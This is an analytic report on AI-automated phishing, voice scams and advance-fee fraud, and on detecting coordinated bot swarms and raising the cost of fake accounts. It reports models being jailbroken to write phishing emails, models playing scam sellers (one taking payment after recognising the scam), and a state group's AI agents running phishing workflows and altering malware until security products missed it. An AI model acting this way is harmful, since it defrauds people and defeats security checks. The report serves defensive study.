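For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), the researchers worked with two Reuters journalists, one of whom helped recruit 108 older people through a seniors' community and a computer club. Each volunteer received one to three AI-written emails. Twelve (11%) clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

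Heiding and Lermen describe these 12 people as "compromised", but none of them entered a password or lost money. The example email they print offers free coffee and contains no facts about the recipient beyond a name, so this was closer to ordinary phishing than to spear phishing. The study didn't compare the AI-written emails with human-written ones, or older people with younger people, so it can't show that AI made the emails more dangerous or that older people are easier to deceive. It does show that commercial models would write phishing emails that some older people clicked on.

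Of the 268 emails, 12 (4.5%) got a click. Meta's model wrote 8 of those 12, while emails written by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models got no clicks. The emails used different templates, so the difference may be due more to the offers than to the models.

### A test on a whole university

The largest trial of AI spear phishing covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave their software only email addresses. It searched the web for each address, summarised what it found, chose a suitable sender from a set of invented identities and wrote the email. The software used small open-weight models and cost about 3 cents per email.

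| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| AI-written, personalised | 10.0% |
| Human-written, personalised | 24.2% |
| AI-written, generic | 3.7% |
| Human-written, generic | 4.1% |

The human author was a senior security researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2024 because the human and the model both wrote individual emails from the same kind of public information. The human did more than twice as well as the model. A stronger model would probably narrow the gap, but the researchers avoided hosted models, partly because they were imitating an attacker who wants to leave no records with an AI developer.

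Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Only employees with information online could receive personalised emails, whereas most of the generic emails went to employees without any. A few hundred employees with information online also received generic emails, and 5.6% to 7.6% of them clicked on the AI-written one, depending on how much information there was. Personalisation raised the click rate by only about half compared with that group.

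The AI's emails got clicks from about 12% of people with short or medium profiles but only 6.3% of those with long ones, so more information didn't make the attack more effective. When the models had more material, their emails used less of it and strayed from the known facts. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unsolicited invitations.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also found that personalisation had a modest effect. Across 1,436 ratings of AI-written spear-phishing messages, the most personalised scored 7.6 points higher than the least personalised on a 100-point scale of convincingness. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases. When Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.22% actually clicked.

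### Which stages the software handled

A phishing campaign has roughly five stages. The two spear-phishing trials automated the early ones and hardly touched the later ones.

| Stage | 2024 trial | University trial |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Software, helped by what participants had said about themselves | Software, from an email address |
| Writing | Software, following instructions that people wrote | Software; people invented the senders and checked every email |
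| Sending | Software | A commercial training platform |
| Following up | No attempt | No attempt |
| Learning from responses | The tool could use its click records, but nobody tested whether this helped | No attempt |

Reviewers removed only four of the university's emails, so an attacker could probably have skipped the review. A more important limitation is that both trials ended when someone clicked, whereas a real attacker would still have to obtain a password, get into an account or persuade somebody to pay.

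### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a real phishing operation that continued after targets clicked the link. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

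The group used Claude to build automated workflows. Some researched and registered web domains and set up servers to send phishing emails. Others sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows' instructions. AI also carried out parts of the later intrusions under the operator's direction, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In one campaign against diplomats and officials, the group took email records from at least eight organisations.

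The operation also used a form of automated learning. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents altered the software until the product no longer recognised it. The agents had clear feedback to learn from, because each product either detected the software or didn't. Anthropic doesn't describe them learning which messages people believed.

People still supervised the operation by choosing the targets and reviewing what the group had stolen. The case is good evidence that a capable state group trusts AI with most of the routine work. But Anthropic doesn't say how many phishing emails the group sent or what share of them worked, so the case can't show whether AI-written emails deceived more officials than human-written ones would have.

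### Phone calls

In the best test of live AI phone calls, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues connected a language model to commercial speech and telephone services (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, 2024). A person supplied the phone number, the target's name, a persona and a goal, and the software held the conversation.

The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at a fictional company and gave them made-up company secrets. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two callers made harmless requests, and the other tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct phone number.

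In all, 124 participants (52%) revealed the secret. The rate was 77% among those who had no warning and 33% among those given the strongest warning, that phone scammers had already attacked the company. Of the 116 who didn't reveal the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague. Offices can teach this response easily, and it works whether or not the employee suspects that the caller is a machine.

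These percentages probably overstate the danger to real offices, because the participants were paid to be helpful and had nothing to lose by revealing a made-up password. The drop from 77% to 33% is more useful than either figure alone, since all the participants played the same game and only the warnings differed.

In a much larger study from July 2026, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues had 4,100 American adults listen to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts instead of taking live calls. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for calls about a relative in distress. Since "might" counts as compliance and nobody was under pressure from a caller, the study measures how plausible the scams sounded rather than how many people would give up information.

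Some of the AI voices did about as well as human ones. Heiding and colleagues still conclude that the main risk now comes from cheap automation rather than from superhuman persuasion. They estimate that paying a human American wages to make such calls would lose money, while several of the AI models could be profitable.

### The arithmetic of cheap attacks

A simple formula shows why cost matters so much. If an attacker approaches *n* people, the profit is

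profit = *n* × (*p* × *v* − *c*)

where *p* is the chance that an approach succeeds, *v* is the money each success brings in and *c* is the cost per target.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, one target in a thousand pays $500, so each target is worth 50 cents on average. If a conversation conducted by a person costs $3, the attacker loses $2.50 per target, or $250,000 across 100,000 targets. If an automated conversation costs 10 cents, the attacker gains 40 cents per target, or $40,000 across the same number.

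The attack is profitable whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. In this example, the human scammer needs one success in about 167 attempts to break even, and the automated one needs one in 5,000. An AI agent could therefore be far less persuasive than a person and still be the better investment. The AI in the German trial got fewer than half as many clicks per email as the human expert, but an attacker could send its emails to everybody.

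For the 2024 trial, Heiding and colleagues split *p* into two parts, the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. They had no good data on the second part, so they used the typical rate at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers, 2.35%. They also assumed that each victim yields $136. On these figures, an AI-written email brings in about $1.72 and costs 5 cents, including a cent for web domains. With the German trial's click rate of 10%, it would still bring in about 32 cents.

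Both results depend heavily on the borrowed 2.35%. At a 10% click rate, the attacker breaks even if about one click in 270 leads to money, and nobody knows whether the actual rate is higher or lower. The researchers also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

Automation also depends on models complying with the instructions. Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure tested this in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), using a common scam in which a seller offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Ten current models played the seller, following instructions that never used the word "scam". Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

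The 61% success rate is weak evidence about *p*, because the same model also played the buyer and had been told to want the furniture. The test is better evidence about cost and about models' willingness to run the scam. Eight of the ten models played the seller in nearly every conversation. Grok 4.7 always refused, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually played the seller but then agreed to take payment on delivery, which makes the scam fail. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised the scam and still took the money.

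### Herley's argument when labour is nearly free

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) that many fraudsters send absurd letters about West African fortunes because the absurdity limits who replies. A more believable story would fool more people, but many of them would reply, ask questions and never pay. Sending letters costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes a lot of work, so fraudsters benefit from a story that puts off nearly everybody except the most gullible, who are the likeliest to pay.

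Herley treats people who take up a scammer's time and pay nothing as the scammer's false positives. If *d* is the share of people who would pay, *G* the net gain from each of them and *C* the cost of an attempt, attacking everybody is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the same condition as *p* > *c*/*v*, because *v* is the net gain plus the cost. If 1% of people would pay, the net gain from each payer has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the scammer needs a way to pick out the likely payers, which the absurd letter provides at no extra cost.

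The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of cheaper labour. A scammer sends a million letters, and each victim pays $500. The absurd letter gets 100 replies and 10 payments, while the believable one gets 10,000 replies and 50 payments.

| Cost of handling each reply | Profit from the absurd letter | Profit from the believable letter |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (human) | $3,000 | −$175,000 |
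| $0.10 (automated) | $4,990 | $24,000 |

Only the absurd letter makes money when people do the work, but the believable one earns almost five times as much when the work is automated. Herley's model allows for this, since he notes that an attacker whose attempts cost nothing, such as a spammer, has little reason to hold back. If he is right, cheap AI should lead scammers to write more believable messages and pursue sceptical people they used to ignore. Advice to look out for ridiculous stories would then protect fewer people.

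Herley's explanation may be wrong. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which letters succeed. The absurd ones might come from inexperienced scammers who rarely earn anything. In that case, AI would still make the letters more believable by writing them better, so a rise in believable scams wouldn't show which explanation was right.

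Sceptical targets may also report the attempt, as well as take up the scammer's time. In the Walmart campaign, 16.81% of employees reported the email, more than twice as many as clicked. A scammer who expects reports still has some reason to deter suspicious people early, even if talking to them takes none of the scammer's time or money.

### From a click to money

In the German study, the university's mail filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, which suggests it could not recognise the attack from the wording. But the researchers had exempted their own server from the filter to make sure the emails arrived. A real attacker has no such exemption and must keep finding senders that mail services will accept. Czybik and colleagues note that the senders' names would have been enough to block their campaign once somebody had noticed the pattern.

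AI can also help filters detect phishing. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for everyday use.

Payment checks can stop a fraud even after the victim has believed it. One of the California volunteers who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. Banks have a stronger reason to make such checks where they must refund victims.

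The attacker then has to collect the money without getting caught. Herley pointed out that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. The profit formula leaves out this limit because it assigns every success the same value, however many there are. If a gang can launder the money of only 50 victims a week, a fifty-first earns it nothing, and cheaper conversations won't help until it finds more mules.

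Spies don't have this problem. GTG-20006 wanted emails and drone designs, which no bank can hold back.

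## Detecting accounts that act together

The mail filter in the German phishing trial checked each email separately and missed nearly all of them. Platforms that check posts one at a time have the same difficulty with a bot swarm. Every post may be polite, well written and even true. The deception is that one operator runs all the accounts, which nobody can see from a single post.

### The limits of judging single posts

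Moderators used to recognise many bots by their clumsy grammar and repeated phrases. Those faults came from the templates and small language models that operators had at the time, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) explains, and better models don't have them. People now recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing, according to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026).

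Software can do much better, but mainly on text that resembles its training examples. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One scored at least 0.976 on text from five models it had never seen, but another fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on a different collection of texts. Text from an unfamiliar model can also be hard to detect. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), detectors trained on text from the models Qwen and Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Detectors trained on academic abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news articles.

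*When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that detectors easily caught social media posts by standard models given only a topic, but did worst on posts by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that larger models write posts that are harder to detect, so detectors need regular retraining on the newest models.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not reliably identify deceptive accounts, because some honest users with weak English ask ChatGPT to tidy up their posts, and some troll-farm employees type every word themselves. Investigators therefore compare accounts with one another to look for coordination, which is how Yang and Menczer could recognise the fox8 botnet when text classifiers failed.

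### From shared actions to clusters

People who don't know each other rarely do the same unusual things repeatedly. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) presents a general detection method based on this idea. The method needs no labelled examples of bots, and it can find human-run accounts as well as automated ones.

1. **List the actions.** The investigator picks a behaviour that would look suspicious if many accounts had it in common, such as re-sharing the same posts, and lists what each account did. Accounts with too few actions drop out.
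2. **Weight the rare ones.** Two accounts that both share a celebrity's post have little in common. Two that both share an obscure leaflet have more, so rare actions count for more.
3. **Compare every pair.** A formula gives each pair of accounts a similarity score.
4. **Keep the strongest links.** Weak links, which could easily be coincidence, disappear.
5. **Examine the clusters.** The accounts that remain connected form groups, and a person looks at what each group was doing.

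In an invented example, three accounts on a platform of 1,000 accounts share three posts each. The weight of a post is log₁₀(1,000/n), where n is the number of accounts that shared it.

| Post | Accounts that shared it | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal video | 100 | 1 | yes | | yes |
| Cat video | 100 | 1 | | yes | |
| First leaflet against a dam | 10 | 2 | yes | yes | |
| Second leaflet against the dam | 10 | 2 | yes | yes | |
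| Soup recipe | 10 | 2 | | | yes |
| Bus timetable | 10 | 2 | | | yes |

To compare two accounts, the investigator adds up the squared weights of the posts they both shared, then divides the sum by the product of the accounts' "lengths". An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all the posts it shared. Here each account has a length of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

- A and B share both leaflets: (4 + 4)/(3 × 3) = 0.89.
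- A and C share only the goal video: 1/9 = 0.11.
- B and C share nothing: 0.

Without the weights, the first two scores would be 0.67 and 0.33, so weighting makes the suspicious pair stand out more. If the investigator keeps links above 0.5, only A and B remain connected.

Two accounts that post against the same dam might simply belong to neighbours who dislike it, and three posts are far too few to tell. For this reason, when Pacheco and colleagues studied re-shares about Syria's White Helmets, they left out accounts with fewer than ten re-shares and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts.

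Keeping only the top 0.5% of links between accounts is practical, but it doesn't show that those links are too strong to be chance. Some links will always rank in the top 0.5%, even if nobody on the platform is cooperating. A better test would shuffle the actions among the accounts many times and count how often a link that strong appears by chance. Pacheco and colleagues suggested this but left it for later work. Timing can also help. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) notes that many people may share the same web link, but they are unlikely to keep doing so within a short time of one another unless they coordinate.

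The method can use almost anything that accounts have in common. In one of the team's five case studies, six accounts took turns using seven usernames, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to collect donations from both sides. A text detector would not have helped there. A swarm whose accounts vary their wording may still leave another kind of trace, such as the increasingly similar re-shares of the cooperating agents in the USC experiment. But the investigator has to guess which kind to look for.

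### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and 0.1% of them belong to a swarm. If its detector catches 95% of the swarm and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it will flag 95,000 swarm accounts and 999,000 others.

| | Swarm accounts | Genuine accounts |
|---|---|---|
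| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Flagged | 95,000 | 999,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 98,901,000 |

Of the 1,094,000 flagged accounts, only 8.7% belong to the swarm. In general,

share of flags that are right = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of all accounts that belong to a swarm (the base rate), *s* is the share of those that the detector catches and *f* is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags. Catching every last swarm account would raise the result only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

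More of the same detector's flags would be right if its target were more common. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts of every kind made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. At a base rate of 4%, about 80% of the flags would be right. Most fake accounts presumably are not part of a swarm, so a platform's success against fakes in general is weak evidence that it could find one.

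A platform can remove many false flags by checking whether flagged accounts share devices, networks and creation times. One account may be flagged by accident, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for 50 flagged accounts opened in the same hour on the same few devices. Suppose the platform runs this check on its 1,094,000 flagged accounts and confirms 80% of the swarm accounts but only 0.5% of the genuine ones. That leaves 76,000 swarm accounts and about 5,000 genuine ones, so about 94% of the remaining flags are right. However, the platform now catches 76% of the swarm instead of 95%.

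This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. For example, both tests would wrongly flag students in one dormitory who use the same network, open accounts in the same week and share the same posts about their rent.

Technical signals can also expose accounts that haven't done anything yet. The 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan were mostly dormant, so there was little behaviour to compare. Meta found them partly through their names, because software had apparently combined Hindi names in ways a native speaker would hardly ever choose. Their registrations also differed from those of ordinary users. Outside researchers can see names but usually can't see devices, internet addresses or registration records, so they have much weaker evidence than the platform.

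### Tests against accounts run by language models

Among the best published scores are those in *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which combined profile data, activity patterns and the text of posts. Its detector was 98.46% accurate on the fox8 accounts and 97.50% accurate on BotSim-24, a set of simulated bots. Some older detectors did far worse on BotSim-24. LMBot, for example, dropped from 89.7% on fox8 to 48.5% on BotSim-24, although CACL, another older detector, scored 97.0%.

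These scores probably overstate how well the detector would work on new networks. Wang and colleagues split each set of accounts at random, so the detector trained on some members of a network and was tested on others. Profile data alone, such as creation dates and follower counts, did as well as the full system on fox8 and slightly better on BotSim-24. The detector may therefore have learned to recognise one operator's accounts rather than accounts run by language models in general. Fox8's operators were also unusually careless, and its accounts date from 2023.

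Even if it performs as well as published, this detector is not accurate enough to use on a whole platform. The published figures correspond to catching 225 of 228 fox8 bots and wrongly flagging 4 of 228 humans. If 0.1% of accounts belonged to a swarm, only about 5% of the accounts it flagged would be swarm accounts.

Detectors are much less accurate on accounts run by an operator they were not trained on. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports tests on archives of 20 Twitter campaigns. Detectors trained and tested on the same state's accounts had F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.92 out of 1, but their scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on another state's accounts. The scores fell even though nobody in the archives was reacting to those detectors.

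Tian and Rizoiu then had simulated agents and detectors train against each other, and used the agents to train a new detector. It scored 0.81 on unfamiliar operators, while one trained only on the archives scored 0.62. However, the researchers built the adaptive agents themselves, and a real operator may adapt differently. They also found that agents trained to attract engagement became easier to catch, because they learned the rapid, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. An operator may therefore have to give up some reach to stay hidden, though not always, since agents that first learned to attract engagement kept their lead after learning to avoid detection.

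Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested whether detectors could find AI-written campaigns among real Telegram channels. They collected about a million messages from 195 public channels and added the campaigns to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram, so they knew exactly which channels were false. They tested detectors for identical text, shared links and simultaneous posting. Each worked very well on campaigns that left the trace it was built to detect, but little better than guessing on the rest.

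A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that repeated its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed on quiet campaigns, where an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would typically have found at most one false channel. This gap is serious because the operator in Anthropic's first case wanted slow, steady contact rather than a burst of attention.

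Antonakaki and Ioannidis also repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents ran the ordinary channels too, and every detector failed. The ordinary channels reacted to the same news in the same style, and a typical one had a similarity score about 40 times higher than in the real data. Testing detectors in simulated networks can therefore give misleading results. Ordinary accounts on real platforms may also become more alike as more people write their posts with AI.

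How an account behaves may be a more lasting clue than what it writes. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) found that models of users' activity consistently beat models of their text at identifying Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. The activity models also needed only short account histories. But human staff ran those accounts, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

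Simply asking a language model whether an account is a bot works less well, at least with older open-weight models. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) reports that such models were 67%, 69% and 81% accurate on three standard sets of accounts. Current models are far more capable and might do better.

### Protest movements look coordinated too

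Coordination detectors are meant to find accounts that share the same images, use the same hashtags and post at the same time, but protest movements ask their supporters to do these things too. Pacheco and colleagues studied images about the Hong Kong protests and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against. Their method could not show whether any of the people behind these accounts were lying about who they were.

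In their data from the 2018 US midterms, the largest cluster on one day was 404 accounts that called for stricter gun laws through an app called Backfire Trump, which posted to the president whenever someone died from gun violence. This case is even harder to judge because the posts were automated and coordinated, but the account holders may have been ordinary campaigners who signed up because they agreed with the message.

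Schroeder and colleagues want detectors to look for inauthentic behaviour rather than false posts, so that no platform or government has to decide what is true. This is a good reason to prefer behavioural detection, but it doesn't make the results politically neutral. In the Telegram test, a setting sensitive enough to catch 80% of a quiet campaign also flagged 30% of ordinary "alternative geopolitics" channels, 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war. The Israeli percentages are rough because there were only eight such channels, but the results still show that the choice of detector can determine which political community gets the false alarms.

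People persuaded by a campaign may be the hardest to tell apart from its members. In the simulated Telegram network, the false alarms often included channels that had repeated the campaign's message in their own words. A platform that removed those channels would be punishing the campaign's targets.

### Meta's case that behavioural detection still works

In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded that behavioural detection still works against influence operations that use AI. All the influence networks in the report used generative AI in some form, and Meta says it identified them through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. In one Russian operation aimed at Hungary, for example, the operators renamed a set of dormant Facebook Pages all at once, just before their campaign began. In another network, aimed at readers in Europe and the US, a group of accounts posted the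 same stories in very quick succession.

This is good evidence that AI-written text doesn't protect an operation from detection, but it doesn't show how many operations Meta misses, because a platform can count only the networks it finds. Meta found the International Burke Institute's accounts after a tip from OpenAI, so that network might have escaped detection if its operators had used an open-weight model.

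Comparing two lists of detected networks could give a rough idea of how many were missed. Suppose a platform finds 40 networks, outside researchers find 20 by their own methods, and 10 are on both lists. The platform found half of the researchers' networks, which suggests that it finds about half of all networks and that about 80 exist. This estimate would probably be too low, because careless operators are likely to be on both lists and careful ones on neither. Tips shared between the platform and the researchers would distort it further, but it would still be better than no estimate.

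A platform could also let outsiders run harmless test accounts to see how many it catches. IntelEye's experiment came close to this by accident, but nobody has published a list of its accounts that would let others check how many Meta caught.

Meta expects its advantage to shrink as agents improve. The speed of detection may become a problem before its accuracy does. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that studies of whole campaigns are often retrospective and hard to do in real time. If a cluster takes three weeks to establish, the finding comes too late for voters in an election that week, though it can still help historians.

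### Labels for users

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let users hide them or move them down their feeds. Users would decide what to do with a labelled post, so a wrong label would do less damage than a wrongful ban.

Accurately labelling swarm accounts might help people resist them, since people in Lee and Lee's group-chat experiment who suspected coordinated pressure often held their original view more firmly. But with the detector in the example above, a platform would label more than ten genuine accounts for every swarm account. A stricter setting would spare most of those genuine accounts but leave much of the swarm unlabelled, and readers might then trust unlabelled posts more than before.

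The proposal also includes scoring posts on the user's device to protect privacy. Detecting coordination requires records of other people's accounts, which a phone doesn't hold, so the platform would presumably have to supply part of the score. User feedback could feed a shared warning system, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a swarm could submit false reports to clear its own posts and blacklist its opponents. They also want companies to tell account holders promptly when a detector has flagged them, which would at least give the students in the dormitory a chance to object.

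Another option is to check a message only when a user asks. Sago, a free chatbot from Mythos Labs, lets people in Southeast Asia forward a suspicious message or job offer and assesses whether it is a scam. Meta, which supported its launch, says many people come back to it. Checking on request avoids most of the base-rate problem, because someone who forwards a message already has a reason to doubt it. It doesn't help people who suspect nothing, and a single post from a political swarm would give such a tool little to examine.

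### Openly marked counter-speech agents

Schroeder and colleagues also consider using AI agents to counter a swarm. These agents would be clearly labelled with who runs them, correct false claims and warn the communities targeted by the swarm. The volunteers in the large persuasion trials knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, so a labelled agent could still be effective. Getting people to talk to it may be harder, since few people in one study were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

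Schroeder and colleagues call this "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", and their worry is justified, because a government that controlled such agents could declare its critics a swarm and flood their conversations with official replies. They would therefore require independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and agents that step in only after someone has verified the manipulation. That verification would still depend on detectors that raise false alarms. Even honest agents could crowd out human voices if there were too many.

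They don't expect these agents to win an arms race. Anger and fear spread more easily than careful corrections, and honest agents can't use invented identities to gain trust. The safest use is probably a small one, such as a labeled account that posts the correct polling hours under a false claim about them.

### A shared observatory and the data it would need

No single organisation sees a whole campaign. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profits and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports. Approved researchers could study sensitive data in a protected environment, and an impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border cases.

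Companies already do some of this among themselves. Meta, for example, exchanges information about fraud with more than 95 partners, and says this has led directly to the removal of hundreds of thousands of accounts, links and other items. An observatory would add people who don't work for the companies, which could have helped settle the dispute over who ran the Malaysian platform. The observatory could also compare separate lists of networks to estimate how many are on none of them.

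Detecting accounts that act together requires data that researchers have been losing. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and many universities could no longer afford studies like that of Pacheco and colleagues. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and replaced it with a library that most news organisations can't use. This helps explain why researchers in 2026 still test detectors on the fox8 accounts and old Twitter archives, or turn to Telegram, where channels are public. A platform's list of removed accounts is an imperfect substitute, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out, because it over-represents the kinds of accounts the platform can already detect.

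The US government has also closed several offices that tracked foreign influence operations. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the successor office of helping to censor Americans. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation.

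Some capacity remains, since American officials knew enough about the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to describe them to the *New York Times* in September 2026. But those officials spoke anonymously, whereas the FBI and its partners had put their names on their advisory about the Russian bot farm two years earlier.

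## Making false accounts costly and proving personhood

Detectors look for existing false accounts. A platform can also make accounts expensive to open, or limit how many one person can have. Schroeder and colleagues think the realistic aim is to raise attackers' costs and risk of discovery, and they don't expect any technical defence to keep out every swarm.

### What a false account costs

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, to confirm that a person is signing up. Vendors get around this check by running *SIM farms*, which hold thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, and selling the codes they receive to customers. One SIM card can be used to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the others.

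In December 2025, a Cambridge team led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek published *Mapping the online manipulation economy* in *Science*. The paper introduced the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks these prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. According to the index's *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. Every day a script collects prices and stock from a few vendors that publish both. The average price gives more weight to larger stocks, so it reflects what vendors offer, which may differ from what they sell.

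In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost an average of $4.93 with a Japanese phone number and $3.24 with an Australian one, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was 26 cents with an American number, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Prices also varied by platform, with worldwide averages of 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

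When the researchers tried to verify false American accounts on Facebook, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to recognise and block. A physical SIM from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a real customer's. If a vendor charges for failures, a 10-cent code that works 21% of the time costs 48 cents per verified account. A platform can therefore make false accounts more expensive by blocking more codes, even if the advertised price stays the same.

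WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy local numbers. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most users noticing. The high price of Japanese numbers therefore probably does little to protect Japanese Facebook users. Labels showing an account's country, like those X has introduced, could help, but many vendors sell ways around them.

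The team also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram (about 11 cents) and 15% on WhatsApp (about 15 cents), but the team found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. The researchers suspect that demand from influence operations caused the increases. That is plausible, because prices rose where operators need local numbers, but the data don't identify the buyers, and scammers may also be busier before elections. State operators often have their own infrastructure, according to Dek, so some of their activity wouldn't affect these prices.

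Governments can also act against the vendors. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Russia banned third-party account registrations, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Good verifications need large banks of phones, which police can find and seize more easily than software. However, if enough vendors remain, customers can switch to another one.

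### Accounts made for stock

Meta thinks the makers of the 575,000 stored accounts from Pakistan probably intended to supply them to other people, although it can't rule out that they planned to use the accounts themselves. Political operators and romance scammers could both buy accounts from such a stock.

575,000 verifications would cost about $46,000 at the index's average of 8 cents for a Meta account. The makers may have paid less if they had their own SIM cards. They could presumably have sold accounts with some history for more than new ones, so they probably lost more than they had spent.

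Removing stored accounts protects users before anyone contacts them and makes the remaining accounts more expensive to supply. If a platform removes half of a maker's accounts before they are sold, the maker has to create two for every one it sells. Meta concedes that such disruption raises costs but rarely ends a threat.

### A simple cost model

An operator who wants to keep *N* accounts running has to replace the ones that the platform removes. If an account costs *a*, survives for *L* months and costs *m* a month to run, then

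monthly cost = *N* × (*a*/*L* + *m*)

The running cost includes the language model and the internet connections. The table uses invented values for a swarm of 1,000 accounts, but the two account prices are close to the index's averages for the United States and Japan.

| Situation | *a* | *L* | *m* | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap accounts that last two weeks | $0.25 | 0.5 | $1 | $1,500 |
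| Expensive accounts | $5 | 0.5 | $1 | $11,000 |
| Cheap accounts, removed ten times sooner | $0.25 | 0.05 | $1 | $6,000 |
| Expensive accounts, removed ten times sooner | $5 | 0.05 | $1 | $101,000 |

Higher account prices and faster removal reinforce each other. Making accounts 20 times as expensive adds $9,500 a month when they last two weeks, but $95,000 when they last a day and a half. A platform that improves its sign-up checks therefore gets more from its detectors, and vice versa. An account that lasts a day and a half also can't build a relationship with anybody, a benefit of fast removal that the formula leaves out.

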